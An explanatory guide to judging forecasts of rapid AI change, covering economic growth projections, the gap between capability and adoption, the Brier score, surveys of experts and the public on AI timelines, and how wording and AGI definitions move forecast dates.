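# How to judge forecasts of rapid AI change

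## What the forecasts say and why observers disagree

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy estimate how much the technology will change output, productivity and employment, usually over the next ten to twenty-five years. Economists, banks, government agencies and AI researchers publish them, and the results are hard to reconcile. By December 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, but most forecasts of US economic growth stayed near 2 to 2.5% a year, close to the country's growth rate in the five years to 2025.

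In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters expected real gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces, adjusted for inflation) to grow by 2.1 to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects slower growth in the longer run. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects 2.2% in 2026 and then an average of 1.8% a year until 2036. That projection already assumes that productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers (CBO, 2026). The think tank AEI puts CBO's allowance for AI at 0.1 percentage points. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD, an organisation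 of mostly rich countries, was somewhat more hopeful on 4 December 2026, saying that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

Other forecasters expect far more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of extra growth over roughly the next ten years, ranging from about 0.07 to about 30 percentage points a year. The two ends measure different things. The 0.07 is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The 30 comes from a model of the world economy built at Epoch AI, a research institute. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict 30% growth for the United States over the decade.

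Comparing forecasts that use different units is a common mistake. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% in a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek. But 0.71% is a ten-year total, while 18% is a yearly rate. When both are expressed as yearly rates, the difference is about 250-fold.

### Two trends in one economy

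Forecasts differ partly because people extrapolate different trends, meaning they extend a measured trend beyond the last data point and assume that what drove it will continue. Some observers extend a capability trend, which measures what AI systems can do, such as their test scores. Others extend an economic trend, which measures the economy as a whole, such as growth in output or employment. Observers in either group can be right about their own trend and still be badly surprised.

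Suppose a new AI service sells 1 unit a year in an economy that otherwise produces 100,000 units. Its sales double every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI service | Everything else | Total | Growth of the total in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,001 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 104,040 | 104,044 | 2.00% |
| 4 | 16 | 108,243 | 108,259 | 2.01% |
| 6 | 64 | 112,616 | 112,680 | 2.03% |
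| 8 | 256 | 117,166 | 117,422 | 2.11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 121,899 | 122,923 | 2.42% |

An observer who watched only the service and predicted a thousandfold rise in ten years was right, but would be disappointed if they also expected the rise to transform the economy within the decade, because the service still makes up only 0.8% of the total. An observer who watched only the total and predicted 2% growth was also right, to within about a tenth of a percentage point, for eight years running. But if both trends continue, the total will grow by 2.8%, 3.6%, 5.1%, 7.8% and 12.8% in the next five years, an acceleration that was almost impossible to see in ten years of good data on the total.

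The total's growth rate is the average of its two parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If the service has a share *s*, the total grows by 100*s* + 2(1 − *s*) per cent. Growth reaches 4%, double its old rate, when *s* is only about 2%. The service's share takes more than a decade of doubling to rise from 0.001% to 2%, and after that, total growth rises quickly.

This arithmetic does not support either observer over the other. The doubling could stop in year 6, and nobody could tell that in advance from the table. Customers might also pay for the new service by spending less on something else, in which case the total would grow more slowly than the table shows. Sales are part of GDP, but test scores are not, and doubling a system's score has no fixed effect on output. Anyone who extends a capability trend therefore needs a further argument to forecast its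 effect on the economy.

### Terms for stating a forecast

Most published growth forecasts are medians. A forecaster's median is the value they think growth is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Their 10th to 90th percentile range shows how unsure they are, because they see a 10% chance that growth will be below that range and a 10% chance that it will be above it. In surveys, "median" can also mean the middle answer when all the responses are ranked. Respondents can give similar medians even when each of them is very unsure about growth.

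An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including doubt about how fast AI will advance. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event has happened. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for both kinds. The median unconditional forecast for US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% a year. The median was 3.3%, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.2 to 5.5%, on the assumption that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. It would be a mistake to quote the 3.3% as what economists expect, or the 2.5% as their view of what very powerful AI would do.

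A median can also hide a significant chance of rapid growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 15% chance of 10% growth and an 85% chance of 2% growth. The median is 2%, which looks like a prediction that little will happen. The probability-weighted average is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2 = 3.2%. Someone planning a pension system would want to know about the 15% chance, which the median doesn't show. Some of the low medians in published growth forecasts may hide similar chances, but the medians alone can't show how many do.

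A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 2 of 20 comparable technologies had raised a country's growth by a full percentage point within ten years (the numbers are invented), the base rate would be 10%. A forecaster who starts from such a record takes the outside view, while one who reasons from the particulars of the case takes the inside view. Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed leaned on the outside view to explain why growth would change little, pointing to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, takes the inside view. He treats the human brain as proof of how much computing power and training data are enough to learn a cognitive task, and argues that AI developers can already match both on most tasks. They still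 lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and he puts the chance that they find one by the end of the decade at around 20%.

The outside view depends on which cases count as comparable, and a technology that can do research may have no good precedent. Forecasters who take the inside view rely on a chain of reasoning that usually has no track record. Erdil starts with a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and halves it to 10% because the model behind it may be wrong. He then argues that other factors should raise the figure again, by an amount he cannot specify.

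### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Likewise, about 80% of outcomes fall inside that forecaster's 10th to 90th percentile ranges. Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

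The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and it rewards calibration and informativeness together. For each question *i* the forecaster states a probability *p*ᵢ. The outcome *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over *N* questions,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 60% to another that does not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is 0.163. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The rain forecaster above would score 0.21, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so anyone comparing scores from different tournaments needs to check which method each one used.

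Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the score used absolute errors instead, a forecaster who believed 70% would do better by announcing 100%.

The score is of limited use for long-range forecasts, because a probability for growth in 2035 can't be scored until 2035, and then it gives only one result, which luck can easily dominate. A forecaster's record on short-range questions is some evidence about their judgement, but those questions differ from the long-range ones.

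### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A forecast of AI-driven growth combines answers to three questions that people often treat as one: what AI will be able to do, how far firms and households will adopt it, and how that adoption will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues similarly complain that such forecasts unavoidably combine predictions about capability with predictions about diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and households once it exists). They divide the debate slightly differently, into capability, economic outcomes and the best policy response.

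The results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can now do some work that very few people can do, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Erdil argues that extrapolation is fairly reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but poor for tasks it cannot do at all. He cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation. A forecaster who expected only better versions of the 2016 systems would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

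Adoption can lag far behind capability. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical images, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists, but hospitals that want to use such a system still face device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' rules. According to OECD figures reported by Xinhua, fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their business processes around it. Optimists reply that investors will pay to clear obstacles if the returns are high enough, and that AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the compliance work. Low use today is compatible with both views, so how quickly use spreads into heavily regulated industries would be more informative.

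The economic effect then depends on how large the affected activities are and whether the gain repeats. If AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 4% of all costs, the economy makes a one-time saving of 2%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate. Industries that AI barely affects may also take up a larger share of spending, which would lower average growth. The very high forecasts assume instead that AI does the research that produces new technology. More output then pays for more AI systems to do research, which raises output again. Growth can keep accelerating this way as long as the research effort expands at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

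AI's mathematical proofs and slow economic growth are easier to reconcile when capability and growth are treated as separate questions. A proof is evidence of capability, but it adds almost nothing to GDP unless somebody builds a product or a process on it. Slow growth in 2026 does not refute forecasts of an acceleration because, as AI Frontiers points out, those forecasts were not about 2026. The proofs do not refute forecasts of slow growth either, since many people who expect slow growth already accept that AI will become far more capable. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a 61% chance, but their median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

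Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about its effect on the economy. For example, both might think there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years. One gives a 50% chance that firms will then adopt it widely and, if they do, a 40% chance that economic growth will exceed 4%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 16%. The other puts the last two at 80% and 70%, which gives about 45%. (Both figures leave out other ways growth could exceed 4%.) Asking either person about the latest AI system would not reveal why their forecasts differ.

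Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham the view that forecasters largely share the same economic logic but disagree about whether transformative capabilities will arrive. In their own analysis of the survey answers, however, Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

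## Reading surveys of public and expert opinion

Surveys can show what a group of people expected from AI on a particular date, and sometimes offer clues to why, but they can't show whose expectations are right. Two surveys from August 2026 are a useful starting point because people inside and outside the industry answered mostly the same questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, polled its own staff and had a polling firm question US adults.

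### Anthropic's staff and the US public

In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anybody would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

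That combination suggests that the gap comes from extrapolation. If the staff had a higher opinion of AI overall, they would probably have rated existing systems more highly too, but they rated them about the same as the public did and expected faster improvement. The two groups also differed about their own jobs. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, describes the strength of that link as nearly identical.

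The groups also disagree about how much time AI saves today, so extrapolation doesn't explain all of their differences. Of the US adults who use AI in their jobs, 26% report that it makes them at least four times as fast at a task, while 59% of Anthropic's staff report a speed-up that large. The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to that difference, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

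The 5.4% growth figure comes from a model that turns survey answers about tasks and time into a growth rate, so it depends on the model as well as the answers. It would be a mistake to report it as the growth rate the public expects. The figure is more than double the median forecast of 2.5% a year for 2025–2029 from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, and it seems unlikely that most members of the public would have named such a high number themselves.

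Another possible explanation for the gap between the staff and the public is experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked. People who see this every day may know something that the public doesn't, but they may also generalise too readily from a software company to hospitals and building sites. Experience may also matter less than one might think, since The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that Claude users' expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent", whatever their experience. However, those users had all chosen to use Claude, and few of them can have worked the way Anthropic's staff do.

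Another explanation is that people who think AI will soon transform science have an unusually good reason to join a company that builds it, so a gap would exist even if working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind. Money could also play a part. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 created hundreds of millionaires. The survey took place three months earlier, but employees who held shares already stood to gain from rapid progress. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that some people join for the wrong reasons, and that the company asks job candidates bluntly about money. This suggests that pay attracts some applicants, but it is not evidence that pay changes their forecasts.

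Who replied probably matters less. The 91% describes the 1,334 staff who answered, and employees less excited about AI may have ignored the survey. But if half the staff had replied (an invented figure) and everyone else thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was out of reach, the share among all staff would still be 45.5%, higher than the public's 39%.

The public's figure also needs a correction. US adults could answer "don't know", and Park reports that 12 to 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those people from the results for that question. If the same range applies to the question about Nobel-level discoveries, only about 31 to 34% of all the adults surveyed expected one by 2030. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions.

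None of this shows which explanation is right. The staff may be right or they may be biased, and the gap alone is equally weak evidence for both. It would help to survey employees before they join and again a year later, or to compare them with people who use AI just as heavily but own no shares in an AI company.

### What an expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a wider range of people. The institute questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute published results from the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

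The most quotable forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both forecasts assume that this happens before 2100, which the median respondent in each group considered 80% likely. An expert who holds both median views therefore sees a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and reaches even odds only in the late 2050s, so it is a misreading to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same assumption, which is about 20% without it. These adjusted figures are approximate because the medians being multiplied may belong to different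 people.

The institute measures AI's overall importance with the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040 and another 35% that it will be at level 9 or 10. The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so it could compare the answers of people who responded both times.

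| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest software task AI will complete by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI will complete 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

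*The two rows on software tasks give median forecasts for an 80% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need.*

The same people answered both times, so new and more enthusiastic members can't explain the rise in expected impact. But the rise was modest. Almost three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. The change was clearer in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. The survey can't show whether these people had learned something about AI's future or were swayed by a year of impressive news.

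The public expected slower progress than the experts did, especially further ahead. The public's median forecast of the longest task AI could complete at the end of 2026 was only about half an hour below the experts'. Its median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. Anthropic's surveys found a similar pattern, in which people roughly agree about AI's current abilities and the next few months but expect very different rates of progress after that. The experts may also have been too cautious. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, the research organisation that measures these task lengths, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which was already close to the experts' median for the end of the year.

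### Expecting change and welcoming it

People can expect AI to change a great deal without worrying about it, and the reverse is also true, so a poll that shows widespread worry is poor evidence that people expect a rapid transformation. On LEAP, experts expected faster progress than the public but were more hopeful and less worried about its effects. For example, 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. However, about two thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

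Most surveys of the public measure attitudes. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared this survey with four others that asked different questions. In all five, more people were negative than positive, but the shares depend heavily on the options offered. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm and found that 34% were positive, compared with 9% in Pew's survey. A reader who saw only those two numbers might think that opinion had changed dramatically.

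*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% to 54%). That answer combines a belief about how fast AI is developing with a view of how fast it should develop, so the 64% can't be converted into a forecast. The question in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring expectations. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 7 in 10 thought it would cut jobs.

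People who are hopeful about AI's effect on the economy are often worried about its effect on jobs. In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults, respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Their overall attitude to AI was slightly negative, at 42 out of 100.

Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026) gives the most detailed picture of hopes and fears. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States for it in November and December 2025. When asked to pick three hopes from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents could choose only three hopes but any number of fears,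 so these figures don't show that people fear job loss more than they hope for cures.

Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. People who distrust AI companies may hold any view of how fast AI will progress, but their distrust could affect how fast it spreads. Most respondents (71%) wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for research and data analysis, which respondents thought AI did especially well. If people act on these preferences as workers and voters, adoption will lag further behind capability. But they may not, since many people use technologies every day that they say they dislike.

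Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. The gap was similar for worry about dependence on AI, at 46% against 62%. Using AI may reassure people, either because they learn to work with it or because they discover its limits. But confident people may also take up new tools earlier, in which case persuading a worried person to use AI would not make them less worried. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably explains the low worry among its heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and at home. Those users are also more likely than average to have been to college, yet people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than people who had not studied beyond high school.

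### How people reacted to two scenarios

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and people may praise it, fear it or trade on it without thinking it likely. Reactions to a widely read scenario are therefore not a survey of opinion, though people sometimes treat them as one.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI that automates AI research might quickly become superhuman. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times the following month that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if things went wrong, he said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on. His comments were evidence that the scenario had reached the top of the US government and that rivalry with China shaped how he thought about it, but not that he believed its timeline. The AI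 researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario as a way of noticing important questions, but he didn't endorse its dates and pointed out that nobody can know the future.

Readers also need to distinguish between sceptics' reactions. Ali Farhadi, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. His comment showed that respected researchers disagreed, but it gave readers little to check. A physicist who writes under the name titotal analysed the model behind the timeline and argued that one of its growth curves led to early dates almost regardless of how capable existing systems were. The forecasters conceded some of the points. This criticism was more informative than Bengio's recommendation or Farhadi's dismissal because anyone with the model could test it.

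In February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that sells investment analysis, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it presented as a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has slumped. Unemployment is above 10% and US shares have fallen by 38%. On the first trading day after publication, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1%. Some companies named in the scenario, including American Express and DoorDash, fell much further. Many news reports linked the falls to Citrini, although investors were also reacting to new US tariffs.

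The 1% fall in share prices is weak evidence that investors believed the scenario. Suppose that the scenario caused the entire fall, and that investors expected to lose 38% if it came true and nothing otherwise. They would then have raised their probability of the scenario by 1/38, or less than 3 percentage points. The true change may have been smaller still, because some traders sell when they expect others to sell.

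Economists and market analysts published replies within days. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were rising and argued that firms would adopt AI more gradually than the scenario assumed. The rise in advertisements was good evidence that the crisis had not begun by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, because a forecaster who expects an acceleration may also expect normal data before it.

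### Checks to run on any survey

How pollsters recruit respondents matters more than how many they recruit. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in online panel and the results can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll suggested that a fifth of Americans under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew got only 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. Both of Anthropic's surveys of the public used opt-in online panels. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or too many graduates, but not for differences that nobody measured. The 52,000-person survey's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only random sampling error, so the true error could be several times larger.

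A survey report may be unclear about who was sampled. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) attributes its results to US adults in the text, but its footnotes describe a survey of adults who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the survey, 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. If only users answered, that figure leaves out people who avoid AI, who may be more worried.

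Readers should find the exact question and the rule for counting answers. Anthropic counted people as worried about job loss if they chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale, so its 64% figure includes people who were only somewhat worried. Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. This doesn't show how likely they thought the threat was, since a person can reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction. Readers should also check summaries by the people who ran the survey. *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a reader of the full report objected that this misreported the answers.

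A survey reflects opinion at the time people answered, which can be long before publication. Anthropic published its Public Record results in June 2026, about six months after the last interviews. Opinions about AI can change faster than that. When pollsters repeated the question about Nobel-level discoveries in September 2026, a month after the first survey, the share of US adults who expected one by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. A trend over several years is reliable only if the question's wording stayed the same. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, which could account for some of the increase in concern since then.

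Incentives affect both the people who pay for a survey and the people who answer it. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but its finding that AI companies are widely distrusted is unflattering, and independent pollsters also found that most Americans are wary. Respondents usually lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong, and some gain from being publicly optimistic or alarmed. The best remedy is to check the same people's earlier forecasts on questions that have since been settled. For instance, if Anthropic's staff had predicted in 2024 what AI would be able to do in 2026, the accuracy of those predictions would be better evidence about their 2030 forecasts than their shareholdings would be.

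## Turning a projection into a checkable claim

A forecaster's record is useful only if the forecasts were precise enough to turn out right or wrong, and many predictions about AI aren't that precise. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also argue that the event almost happened, or that it still will. A forecast leaves much less room for these problems if it includes a date, a measure and an agreed way to settle the question.

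In *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, the blog Astral Codex Ten replaces "Will Congress do a good job?", which has no agreed answer, with "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" Pollsters may publish different ratings, so the blog's preferred version also names one newspaper's tracker and uses its first update after that date.

### From one sentence to three questions

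Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, recommends Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A forecast passes if someone who really saw the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "AI will replace most office work soon" fails because "soon" has no date and "most" could refer to tasks, hours or jobs. "Replace" could also mean that AI is able to do the work, that firms use it to do the work, or that people have lost their jobs.

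When a theme is too broad to pass the test, Metaculus suggests splitting it into several specific questions. The procedure is the same for each one. The author picks one meaning and finds a number that somebody already publishes for it, then sets a threshold and a calendar date. The author also names the source that will settle the question, with a fallback in case that source disappears. The last step is to look for ways the answer could be "yes" even though the original claim was false, or "no" even though it was true. The three meanings of "replace" might produce these questions:

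- Capability: by December 31, 2028, will METR report that an AI system completes software tasks that take an expert 40 hours, with at least 80% success?
- Adoption: will the St. Louis Fed's study estimate that generative AI assisted with more than half of US work hours in 2030?
- Economic outcome: will US employment in office and administrative support occupations in May 2030, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, be less than half its May 2025 level?

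The capability question is easy to settle but covers only software. It also needs a rule for how to settle it if METR stops publishing or has no tasks that long. A blind comparison of human and AI work from twenty office occupations would be closer to the original claim, but somebody would have to pay for it and choose the judges.

The adoption question adapts one that LEAP's panellists answered. The prediction-market site Manifold reproduces the original wording in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*. That wording allows an expert panel to select a similar study instead of the St. Louis Fed's. Manifold's traders gave about a 20% chance that AI would assist more than half of US work hours in 2030. But "assisted" is much weaker than "replaced", since a clerk who drafts every letter with AI still has a job.

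Employment could halve because of a recession, or hold steady because clerks moved on to new tasks after AI took over their old ones. Adding "because of AI" to the question would bring it closer to the claim, but someone would have to judge the cause, so it is usually better to settle the number first and argue about the cause separately. A person who agreed with the original sentence might give the three questions probabilities of 90%, 30% and 3% (invented figures), which would mean they had agreed to a much weaker claim than the sentence seemed to make.

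A forecast question can be precise without measuring anything important. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, and a summary described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them thought an early win would mean little. The human baseline dates from 2024, many questions are about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one could pass by luck. If 20 systems each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing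 down AI's success, but repeated attempts do make a lucky pass more likely.

### How the definition moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. On a separate question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

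The questions about tasks and occupations both told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they note two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have pushed their dates later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not due to chance in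 one sample.

The answer format also mattered. A random half of respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities, such as 50%. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. Because the formats were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference.

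These dates are now outdated. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But the survey is still good evidence that two reasonable wordings can produce dates decades apart, and anyone who quotes 2047 from it as "what AI researchers expected" should also quote 2116.

LEAP's AGI question is different again. The full definition, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, sets these conditions:

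- the system is commercially available;
- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is easier to meet than that of Grace and colleagues because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. If an employee costs $50 an hour, a system that costs $250 an hour still counts, although few firms would save money by using it. AGI in this sense could therefore exist for some time before it replaced many office workers. But the system must pass in "every" occupation, so failing in just one would disqualify it. A footnote on the same page gives another version, in which AI outperforms "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.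 That version sets a higher standard of performance but allows more exceptions.

Metaculus has two AGI questions with different criteria, and in autumn 2026 their median dates were about three years apart. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), uses tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass, including a fairly lenient Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by conversation. The harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, uses tests that at least some people could pass. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine.

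| What AI must do | Who answered | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the "weakly general" tests | Metaculus users, autumn 2026 | September 2027 |
| Pass the "general" tests | Metaculus users, autumn 2026 | November 2030 |
| Meet LEAP's definition of AGI | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

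Different groups answered at different times, so the table shows the effect of wording only where two rows come from the same source. Under some definitions, AGI already exists. The consultancy Forrester says so in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using its own 2025 definition of AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. That claim is consistent with LEAP's 2050 because the two use different definitions.

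### When opinion settles the question

LEAP's AGI question is settled by a majority vote of the panellists rather than by a published number. Metaculus advises question writers to avoid questions that depend on somebody using particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vaguer ones. One question on its site was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI. That was easy to settle (the answer was no), but it was about a company's announcement and only indirectly about the system.

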